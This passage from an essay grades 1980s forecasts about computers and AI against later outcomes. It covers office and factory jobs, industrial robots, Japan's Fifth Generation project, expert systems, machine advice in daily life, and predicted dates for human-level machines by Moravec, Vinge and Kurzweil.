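The comparison counts only programmers. Levin and Rumberger were right about kitchen jobs but underestimated growth in computing as a whole. The number of systems analysts and computer scientists grew by 554,000 over the same period, nearly three times the increase the bureau had expected. Adding them to the programmers brings the total increase in computing jobs to 673,000, which is much closer to the figure for food but still below it.

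### Robots in factories

Forecasts about factories centred on industrial robots, of which the United States had roughly 7,000 in 1983. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), Hunt and Hunt forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990. They expected these to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000, many of them for technicians. They considered this a sober estimate, while others were predicting a revolution.

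The forecast was still too high. The country had about 40,000 robots in 1990, after carmakers, the main buyers, cut their orders in the second half of the 1980s. The total reached 50,000 around 1993, a delay ratio of about 1.4. Nobody counted the jobs that the robots eliminated, but Hunt and Hunt had assumed about two jobs for each robot. On that assumption, robots would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs by 1990, less than half a per cent of the 17.7 million jobs in manufacturing.

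In 1982 Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that robots then on sale could in theory do the work of about 1 million of 8 million factory operatives, and that robots with better senses could do the work of 3 million. They thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all the operatives by 2025. In 2023 American factories had about 380,000 robots, more than fifty times as many as in 1983, but they still employed more than 6 million production workers.

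The Office of Technology Assessment gave no total for robots, and it warned that the available data could show only the likely direction of change. It expected programmable automation, which includes robots and computer-controlled machine tools, to reduce the number of factory jobs without necessarily causing significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s. It predicted that the firms making the machines would create fewer jobs than the firms using them would lose. It argued that changes in demand and trade affected employment much more than changes in production technology did.

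That argument has held up well. Manufacturing employed 17.3 million people in 2000, slightly fewer than in 1990. By 2010 employment had fallen to 11.5 million, after a surge of imports from China and a severe recession. The office forecast occupations less accurately. It expected technicians to become more prominent in factories and engineers to make up a growing share of the workforce. But between 1984 and 1995 the number of electronic technicians rose by only 2 per cent across the whole economy, and the number of mechanical engineers by 1 per cent, partly because the government cut defence spending.

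In 1988 the bureau's economists forecast that the number of machine operators, assemblers and labourers would grow by 1 per cent by 2000. It grew by 14 per cent. Alpert and Auyer say the forecast was too low mainly because the economists overestimated how much automation would reduce demand for workers.

### The grades

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin: clerical work falls to about 11% of jobs | 2000 | About 20%, and 17% in 2023 | Wrong |
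| Leontief and Duchin: 7% fewer secretaries and typists | 1995 | No change or a larger fall, depending on the survey | Right |
| Leontief and Duchin: 18% fewer bank tellers | 1995 | Happened around 2020 | Right but late |
| Leontief and Duchin: no dramatic unemployment if workers can adapt | 2000 | 4% unemployed | Right |
| Roessner: about 290,000 bank tellers | 2000 | 555,000, and about 350,000 in 2023 | Wrong |
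| Roessner: voice input in widespread use | 1992 | Around 2011, on smartphones | Right but late |
| Roessner: software that writes itself | 1998 | Early 2020s | Right but late |
| Drennan: clerical jobs grow more slowly than others in six industries | 1990 | Slightly slower growth nationally | Right, on direction |
| Bureau: clerical jobs grow at about the average rate | 1995 | They did | Right |
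| Bureau: 30% more secretaries and bank tellers | 1995 | About 10% more of each, from 1984 | Partly right |
| Bureau: more typists, fewer data entry workers | 1995 | The reverse | Wrong |
| Hunt and Hunt: average to slightly below-average clerical growth | About 1996 | 20.5%, against 21.8% for all jobs | Right |
| Levin and Rumberger: far more new jobs in kitchens than in programming | 1990 | Nearly eight to one, 1984–95 | Right |
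| Hunt and Hunt: at least 50,000 robots | 1990 | Around 1993 | Right but late |
| Ayres and Miller: robots replace almost all factory operatives | 2025 | More than 6 million production workers | Wrong |
| Office of Technology Assessment: fewer factory jobs, no large rise in unemployment | 2000 | Slightly fewer jobs, 4% unemployed | Right |

Roessner's delay ratios are about 3.4 for voice input and 2.8 for software. The software ratio is uncertain because "self-generating" could mean anything from a program that completes a line of code to one that builds a whole application. The grade for Ayres and Miller is harsh for the same reason as Barnaby's, since they only called the outcome conceivable. Drennan's grade is based on national figures because the bureau's evaluations do not cover his six industries separately.

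## Expert knowledge for everyone: the economy and daily life

Most forecasts about clerks and factory workers treated the computer as a machine that takes over tasks. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford scientist who pioneered expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck went further and predicted that machines would soon hold the working knowledge of doctors, engineers and managers. They expected countries to sell this knowledge much as others sold oil, and they thought Japan would get there first. Other writers of the period asked how such machines would affect medicine, schools and family life.

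### Japan's plan for the 1990s

The Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 and opened the project's research institute, ICOT, in Tokyo the following April. It aimed to build, within about ten years, computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn and draw inferences. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their 1983 book, put the planned government spending at about $450 million and expected companies to match or double it. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, began with forty researchers and insisted that all be under 35. When his hardware team proposed a two-year schedule for the first machine, he angrily demanded a year and a half.

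The design relied on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out the steps. For example, a program might have a list of parents and children, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Ken's grandparents, the machine looks up his parents and then their parents. Each match between a question and a fact or rule is one logical inference. A machine with two processors can search the mother's family on one and the father's on the other, so ICOT's engineers hoped to gain speed by adding processors. *Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts, 1984), an article for users of early online services, gave the target as more than 100 million inferences a second by 1990.

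John McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, and the answer was "no-one". McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, had little doubt that the parallel machines would work, since building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted that the rest of the plan would be achieved in ten years, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

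### What ICOT delivered

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the prototype finished in 1992 used about 1,000 processors and had its own language and operating system. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put its speed at about 100 million inferences a second and concluded that the project had exceeded its target, though he noted that these inferences might not quite match the original definition. ICOT reported that the prototype ran practical problems at several dozen to hundreds of times the speed of a single processor.

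Researchers used the machine for legal reasoning, genetics and proving theorems, but nobody could hold an open conversation with it. More speed helps little with problems where the possibilities multiply at each step. If each step offers ten, a machine 1,000 times as fast can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. People also had to write down the facts and rules the machine used.

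*Report* (Shapiro 1992) describes a workshop at which logic programmers repeatedly praised the project and urged two government officials to extend it. Most speakers thought the software would matter more in the long run than the hardware, and some called the hardware spending a mistake. They also agreed that the software would have had more influence if it had not run only on the project's own machines. Because these speakers wanted their field to keep its funding, their criticism of the hardware is more convincing than their praise.

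*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total investment as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected $450 million from the government, which was ¥99 billion at the 1981 rate of about 220 yen to the dollar. The project therefore received little more than half the expected amount in yen, and the dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen a great deal. The shortfall does little to explain the missed goals, because the project met its speed target, which required expensive hardware, and missed the targets that depended on new ideas.

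### Knowledge as the wealth of nations

Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that national wealth had once depended on land, labour and capital but would come to depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. Japan had few natural resources, so it had the most to gain. They expected the new machines to raise the productivity of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude" and to give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world, perhaps by the mid-1990s. In a passage of the book that Garvey quotes, they warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

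In 1995 Japan's income per person, converted into dollars, was about 50 per cent higher than America's because of a very strong yen and decades of exporting cars and electronics. That lead should not count as a success for the forecast. Japan's growth had already stalled, and by 2024 its income per person was less than half of America's. American companies led the world in software, processors and internet services, and had built those businesses with very little help from expert systems.

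Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning helped to bring about large research programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe. Those programmes mostly missed their AI goals too, so the two writers could hardly argue that their warning was the reason Japan fell behind.

The general claim about knowledge has held up better than the claim about Japan. Several of the world's most valuable companies now sell chip designs, software or online services, though natural resources still matter. Feigenbaum and McCorduck named Norway among the countries whose oil wealth had caused economic trouble, but Norway's income per person is now more than twice Japan's.

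| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICOT: 100 million inferences a second | 1992 | About 100 million, perhaps by a looser definition | Right |
| ICOT: computers that converse and understand speech and pictures | 1992 | Chatbots with voice and vision, 2023 | Right but late |
| McCarthy: the machines will work, but common sense will not come in ten years | 1992 | Both happened | Right |
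| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: Japan gains an unequivocal advantage | About 1995 | Japan stagnated | Wrong |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: knowledge workers become at least ten times as productive | 1990s | Output per hour in American business roughly doubled in forty years | Wrong |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: national wealth depends on knowledge | No date | True of many leading companies, less so of oil states | Partly right |

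The delay ratio for conversation, speech and pictures is 3.8, counted from the announcement in 1981.

### Why the market for expertise failed

In August 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna with members from both East and West, prepared a meeting on the future of AI. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) includes a market forecast by Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale. They expected "tremendous" demand for intelligent systems and thought that within ten years every major software product would need an AI interface. They foresaw one obstacle, a severe shortage of trained people. Big software companies began adding AI assistants to their main products in 2023, 40 years after the forecast, which gives a delay ratio of 4.0.

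Companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 alone, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, none of which exists today, sold "shells", which were expert systems without any knowledge in them. But customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their own trade, because acquiring it was the main cost.

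Sales of expert systems are hard to total because large firms built many for their own use and makers of databases such as Oracle later included rules as an ordinary feature. Paper titles from an annual conference on AI systems in actual use give a rough measure of interest. Senator found the word "expert" in 6 of 30 titles in 1989 and 1 of 17 in 1995, although fashions in titles explain part of the fall. Related markets also disappointed. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, reports that American robot sales dropped from nearly $600 million in 1985 to $475 million in 1986 and then barely recovered.

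Extracting rules from specialists was difficult because the best ones often did not know how they reached their answers. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, pointed out in her paper for the Vienna institute that recordings of expert radiologists' eye movements show they do not look over X-rays the way they say they do. She suggested interviewing competent people who still had to think through each case, because they could explain themselves better, although they were also wrong more often.

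Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of their field. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, liked to point out that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles if given a description of a rusty car. He began the CYC project in 1984 to write down by hand the common sense that would prevent such mistakes, and the work went on for decades.

Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. Boden warned that the interactions between rules would eventually become too difficult to control. A system with 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, and one with 5,000 rules has about 12.5 million. Most pairs never conflict, but someone changing a rule cannot easily tell which ones will.

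Even an accurate program could be of little use. Roberts wrote in 1984 that hospitals were using the diagnostic program MYCIN routinely, but it never went into routine use. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatment recommendations, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of those from individual Stanford specialists. But a doctor had to spend about half an hour typing in answers. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job. If it takes a tenth of a doctor's time and a program halves that, the doctor saves at most 5 per cent of the day.

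### The warning of 1984

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel the American AI association held in August 1984, near the height of the boom, on whether the field was heading for a downturn. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to drive, the Japanese government would withdraw from computing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He did not think this likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

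The panel disagreed about what would happen when customers were disappointed. Schank said the press was irrelevant and big business was the danger. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often learned the subject from a book. He expected company presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department when these groups produced too little. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had developed the XCON configuration system, thought customers who got something useful, even if less than they had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but expected government funding to last and probably grow.

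The warning about funding proved right. Within five years DARPA had made its cuts and the market for AI computers had collapsed. Researchers did start to avoid the term "AI" in their proposals. The worst case was only partly right, since Japan completed its project and all four leading tool companies survived until at least the late 1990s. The milder version happened instead. Drew McDermott had also considered that version unlikely, so his scenario deserves a better grade than his estimate of its likelihood.

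Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about funding. Schank correctly predicted that companies would lose patience, but there is little evidence that their complaints caused the cuts at DARPA, where Jacob Schwartz had his own doubts about expert systems.

### Forecasts for private life

In 1983 Boden expected programs for medical, legal and financial advice to make the public less dependent on professionals. She discussed this under the heading of the next ten years, so it is fair to judge the forecast as of 1993. She partly welcomed the change, but thought it would be dangerous for people to rely on programs that were inadequate or that nobody fully understood. She also feared that home terminals would isolate people even more than television did. Some writers were already predicting artificial friends. Boden thought these writers grossly underestimated the technical difficulties,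 but she also thought human contact might still suffer to some degree.

Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University listed machines that would teach in schools, give advice on medicine, shopping, cooking and travel, and do housework. He gave no dates but said it would take a long time. Schank and Slade expected that within 10 or 20 years teachers would spend less time preparing lessons and correcting homework, and more on the social side of school. Tibor Vámos, a Hungarian computer scientist, wrote that some people dreamed of a household robot in the 1990s, but that he regularly did the housework himself and was "not so optimistic".

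The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted what the world would be like in 2019 in an essay for the *Toronto Star* at the end of 1983. He expected robots to enter the home within a generation. He thought schools would still exist, but mainly to inspire curiosity, which children would satisfy on a computer at home, at their own speed.

The most detailed picture of home life appeared in the *Los Angeles Times* magazine in April 1988. Nicole Yorkin drew on the predictions of 30 futurologists to describe a local family in 2013. In IEEE Spectrum's summary, the family has a robot dog and two robots, costing about $5,000 each, that cook, clean and wash clothes. The refrigerator keeps a list of its contents. The father's car guides him with an electronic map and can drive itself along "electro lanes" built into major highways.

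Rosenberg, a computer scientist in Vancouver, focused more on the risks. He expected AI to worsen the loss of skills at work and to help governments and companies search people's records and conversations. He also warned that a program that could handle English would seem to understand more than it did, so people would trust it too much. He doubted the golden age of leisure that the publicity for AI promised, because nobody had explained how the owners of the machines would come to share the wealth.

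Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and listen patiently to their stories. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the idea in a review. In an exchange of letters in December 1983, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the robot an obvious send-up, and Weizenbaum replied that somebody could and would build such a machine. He was right about the listening. In 2022 New York State began giving hundreds of older residents a talking tabletop companion called ElliQ, though it cannot bathe them.

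### How machine advice reached the public

Expert advice based on written rules did reach the public, though it was not very good. In the 2000s health websites began to offer symptom checkers, which ask questions and list possible illnesses. Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers in 2015 and found that the correct diagnosis came first in only 34 per cent of cases.

Machine advice became popular after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, almost forty years after Boden's paper. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Senator describes large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, which they learn from internet text instead of from interviews with specialists. This removes the bottleneck that held back expert systems and makes the models far less narrow. But nobody has checked all that text, and the knowledge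 is stored in a vast set of numbers that people can hardly inspect, whereas an expert system could list the rules it had used.

Boden came closest to foreseeing this method. She reported that some researchers believed a network with a general learning procedure could discover the structure of almost anything from enough examples. She wrote that nobody could test the idea properly without suitable hardware, which arrived nearly thirty years later.

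The best recent evidence on diagnosis is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. Generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the more typical emergency cases are a fairer test. On those, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent. Both leads are much larger than MYCIN's, but the simulated patients did not forget their symptoms or describe them badly, as real patients can.

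Researchers have now measured some of the loss of skill that Rosenberg feared. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The doctors' workload and patients may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole drop. A randomised trial in a Turkish high school gives stronger evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that, compared with pupils who had never used a chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

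In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week.

Boden's worry about isolation is harder to judge. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to use it that way. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

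Errors still limit how far people should trust the advice. In October, 14 per cent of seven chatbots' answers about how and where to vote were wrong or out of date, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude, whose maker said that some of its safeguards may have been inactive during part of the test. At the overall rate, and if errors are independent, a person who asks five questions has a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.86⁵). The wrong answers are as fluent as the right ones, which is the danger Rosenberg described. Since 2023 courts have repeatedly fined lawyers for citing cases that chatbots had invented.

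### The grades for daily life

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Grade | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boden: the public depends less on professionals for advice | 1993 | Chatbots, from late 2022 | Right but late | Wrong: learned models, not written rules |
| Nagao: machines advise on medicine, shopping, cooking and travel, but not soon | No date | They do | Right | Wrong: few people entered the knowledge by hand |
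| Schank and Slade: teachers spend less time on lessons and homework | 2003 | Around 2024 | Right but late | Partly right: general chatbots more than tutoring programs |
| Asimov: children learn mainly at a computer at home | 2019 | Online lessons are common, but school remains central | Partly right | Right about networks |
| Asimov: robots enter the home | 2019 | Robot vacuum cleaners, from about 2002 | Partly right | Simple machines for one task |
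| Los Angeles: two robots cook, clean and wash clothes | 2013 | Not in ordinary homes by December 2026 | Wrong | Not tested |
| Vámos: no household robot in the 1990s | 2000 | None in general use | Right | Right: housework is hard |
| Los Angeles: refrigerators list their contents | 2013 | On sale, but rare | Partly right | Right, though owners had to do much of the listing |
| Los Angeles: family cars can drive themselves on highways | 2013 | Hands-free systems from 2017, but the driver must watch | Partly right | Wrong: cameras and maps, not special lanes |
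| Rosenberg: AI makes it easier to search records and conversations | No date | American intelligence agencies turn recorded speech into searchable text | Right | Right |
| Rosenberg: AI worsens the loss of skills | No date | Measured in some doctors and pupils | Partly right | Right: people practise less |
| Rosenberg: people trust fluent programs too much | No date | Invented court cases | Right | Right |
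| Boden: men have more leisure and move into caring jobs | 1993 | Men rose from 4 to about 12 per cent of American nurses by 2023, but working hours hardly fell | Partly right | Wrong: automation did not free them |
| Boden: computers reduce human contact to some degree | 1993 | AI companions are common among the young, and most still have close friends | Partly right | Cause and effect unclear |

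The delay ratio is 3.9 for advice to the public, about 2.1 for teachers' time, and at least 1.5 for the two Los Angeles robots. A few companies now sell humanoid robots for the home at several times the forecast price, so the robots' grade could change within a few years. The grade for human contact is the least certain, because Boden wrote "some degree" without specifying how much, and researchers have not yet followed young users long enough to separate cause from effect.

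## Dates for machines as capable as people

Forecasts about wages, household robots and automated armies often depended on when machines were expected to match people in general ability. In his 1984 article on employment, Nils Nilsson reported that many AI scientists expected computers to equal human mental abilities "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". No machine had matched people across the full range of mental work by 2004, or by December 2026, so the early date was wrong, with a delay ratio of at least 2.1 (42 years elapsed / 20 years forecast). The scientists were sure only of the later date, 2034, which has not yet arrived.

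Nilsson gave no calculation for either date, but Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had programmed the Stanford Cart to find its way by camera, gave one for his own forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina because it was the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He estimated the computing a robot would need to do the retina's job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a later version of his calculation that gives the retina's share in detail:

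1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 1 billion, instructions a second.
4. In 1988 Moravec took the brain to be worth about 10,000 retinas, based on its number of neurons. That made 10 trillion operations a second.

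In his later essay *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec compared the retina's computing power to that of one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the 1980s, and the brain's to that of ten thousand.

Moravec based his dates on the historical fall in the price of computing. If it continued, he wrote in *Mind Children*, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. For the price to fall from $10 million to $1,000 in twenty years, it must halve 13.3 times, or once every 18 months. A Cray 2 cost somewhat more than $10 million in 1985 and had a ten-thousandth of the necessary power. At the same rate, a machine at that price would reach the target around 2005, and a $1,000 machine around 2025.

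Hardware met both forecasts before their deadlines. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console with a theoretical peak of about 12 trillion. The delay ratios are about 0.7 and 0.8. Moravec later remembered the price in his second forecast as $10,000, ten times the figure in the book.

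### What the calculation left out

The estimate of the brain's computing power was much less certain than the price trend. By the time of *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec was comparing the brain with the retina by size instead of by number of neurons, which raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations. But if prices halve every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only five years.

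Moravec's error could have been much larger if matching the retina had required simulating its cells. In a 1985 *Byte* article, quoted by a forum user in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, John Stevens estimated that a Cray would take at least several minutes to simulate a single retinal cell for a hundredth of a second. If it took three minutes, simulating 10 million such cells in real time would require 180 billion Crays, rather than the one in Moravec's estimate, and would delay his dates by about 56 years. Moravec wanted a machine that did the same job as the retina, whatever went on inside its cells. Present vision programs support his choice, because they recognise objects without simulating the chemistry of a neuron.

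Moravec also had to assume that somebody would write the software. He expected the programs to evolve as computers grew more powerful, and in 1998 he wrote that the growth of computing power determined how quickly intelligent machines developed. His adviser, John McCarthy, had argued in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

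Moravec and McCarthy were each partly right. The Virginia Tech machine was fast enough by Moravec's 1988 count, but nobody had a program that would make it think. The programs that eventually worked, however, needed far more computing than McCarthy had supposed, largely because they have to learn. Moravec had counted only the computing needed to run a mind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even a model that needed a tenth of that would have taken about 32,000 years to train on the Virginia Tech machine.

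Moravec had also given earlier dates. In the mid-1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years, and at the end of that decade he estimated about twenty years with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Neither effort took place, so neither forecast can be graded. One heading in *Mind Children* is "Human equivalence in 40 years", and readers still disagree about whether it refers to computing power or to intelligence. The book is clearer about robots half a century away, around 2038, which Moravec expected to reason astonishingly better than people but to see and move only about as well.

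### Vinge's singularity

In a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would "soon create intelligences greater than our own" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*). These would replace people as the source of new ideas, so nobody could foresee what came next. He compared this point to the centre of a black hole and called it a singularity. He thought it already troubled science-fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war in the plot to slow progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

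That remark, the closest the quoted passage comes to a date, implies that the greater intelligences would arrive by 2083 at the latest, so that part is not yet due. The claim about prediction cannot be graded. Forecasters' errors before and after such machines appear could in principle be compared, but long-range forecasts already miss so often that a difference would be hard to see. Vinge gave a firmer date only in 1993, when he wrote in *The coming technological Singularity* that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the trend in hardware. That forecast falls outside the 1980s, and its deadline passed in 2023 without such a machine.

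### Kurzweil on chess and conversation

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines for the blind, wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. He expected a computer to become world chess champion "before the end of the century", as quoted in Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil*. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives his date as 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so he was right by either date.

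According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the chess computer Deep Thought, report that Kasparov answered "No way" when asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in November 1988.

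Kurzweil had estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level program would have to look, and then when special-purpose computers would be fast enough. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a good search can skip most of them, so looking ahead one more move by either player takes about six times as much computing. Deep Thought examined roughly 700,000 positions a second and Deep Blue up to 200 million, enough to look about three moves further. This reasoning suited chess because people already had a method that played predictably better on faster computers.

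In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In *Passing the Turing Test*, Kurzweil expected the first reports of a computer passing to appear between 2001 and 2010, followed by complaints that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time. He thought computers would not pass beyond reasonable dispute until sometime between 2020 and 2070.

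The first widely reported pass of the Turing test came in 2014, when a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Critics raised much the same complaints Kurzweil had predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. Those conversations also lasted only five minutes, so there is still no undisputed pass. Kurzweil had said he would bet on Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of AI, living long enough for a computer to fool him as the judge, but Dreyfus died in 2017.

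Kurzweil's record depends heavily on who grades it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil himself marked 102 of the 108 predictions in a later book as entirely or essentially correct.

### Brain-style computers in 1989

While Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated computing power, other researchers were returning to neural networks, a different way of using it. In February 1989 *Popular Science* published an article on these networks by Naomi Freundlich, which the magazine has reprinted in *From the archives*. Her main example was NETtalk, a network with 300 artificial neurons and more than 10,000 connections that learned to read English aloud. For each letter, the program compared the sound it had chosen with the correct one and weakened the connections that had contributed to the error. It babbled at first, but after training on 1,000 words it could produce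 a 20,000-word pronouncing dictionary, including words it had never seen.

Freundlich reported that businesses hoped for machines that recognised handwriting and faces, and the armed forces hoped for target recognition and self-steering tanks. A DARPA study had recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years, and projected that within five years a network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system.

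The applications arrived in roughly the expected form. By about 2000, neural networks were reading more than a tenth of American cheques, and face recognition became common in the 2010s. A network the size of a bee's brain took longer. A bee has about a million neurons and perhaps a billion connections, and Google trained the first well-known network with that many connections in 2012 (a delay ratio of 4.8, counted from 1988). *Popular Science* now says the missing ingredient was data, which the internet later supplied. These forecasts were right about the method, unlike DARPA's 1983 plan, but hardly anyone in 1989 presented NETtalk as a step towards a machine that could do a person's job.

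### The case against expert machines

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research there, thought faster computers would not help if programmers misunderstood expertise. In *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), they argued that beginners follow rules, whereas experts recognise situations. Their book *Mind over machine* (1986) expanded this into five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

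Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, explain the stages of skill with the example of driving. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver coming to a bend works out whether the car is going too fast. A proficient driver feels that it is, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down without having to decide. If a programmer asks an expert for rules, the expert can only recite the ones beginners learn, so the resulting program performs like a beginner, only faster and more accurately.

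They had some evidence for this. Stuart Dreyfus had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he was not working through rules. In a comparison using 43 confirmed diagnoses, the medical program Internist-I missed 18, hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of experts missed 8.

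In 1984 the Dreyfus brothers forecast that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." This was true of most expert systems, but MYCIN had already done slightly better than individual Stanford specialists in a 1979 evaluation. Deep Blue is another exception, since grandmasters helped write its rules for judging positions, although its strength came mainly from search. In his *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), McCarthy accepted most of the brothers' history of the field and said he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem.

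The Dreyfus brothers also claimed, wrongly, that most expertise depends on human qualities that no machine could ever imitate. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game whose masters often cannot explain their moves. In 2024 DeepMind described a neural network that played online speed chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead, much as Kaplan had seemed to. Both programs learned from large numbers of games, and their success does support the brothers' account of how experts think.

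The brothers saw that neural networks fitted their theory better than rules did, but they doubted networks too. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) says that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A network can fit all its training examples and still learn the wrong pattern. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) retells the legend of a network that seemed to detect tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The brothers suspected that a network would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. They were only partly right. Networks still learn such shortcuts, but large language models cope with most everyday situations without a body.

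### Machines and people in late 2026

Machines can now do some of the hardest mental work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026), he found it with the company's AI, Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

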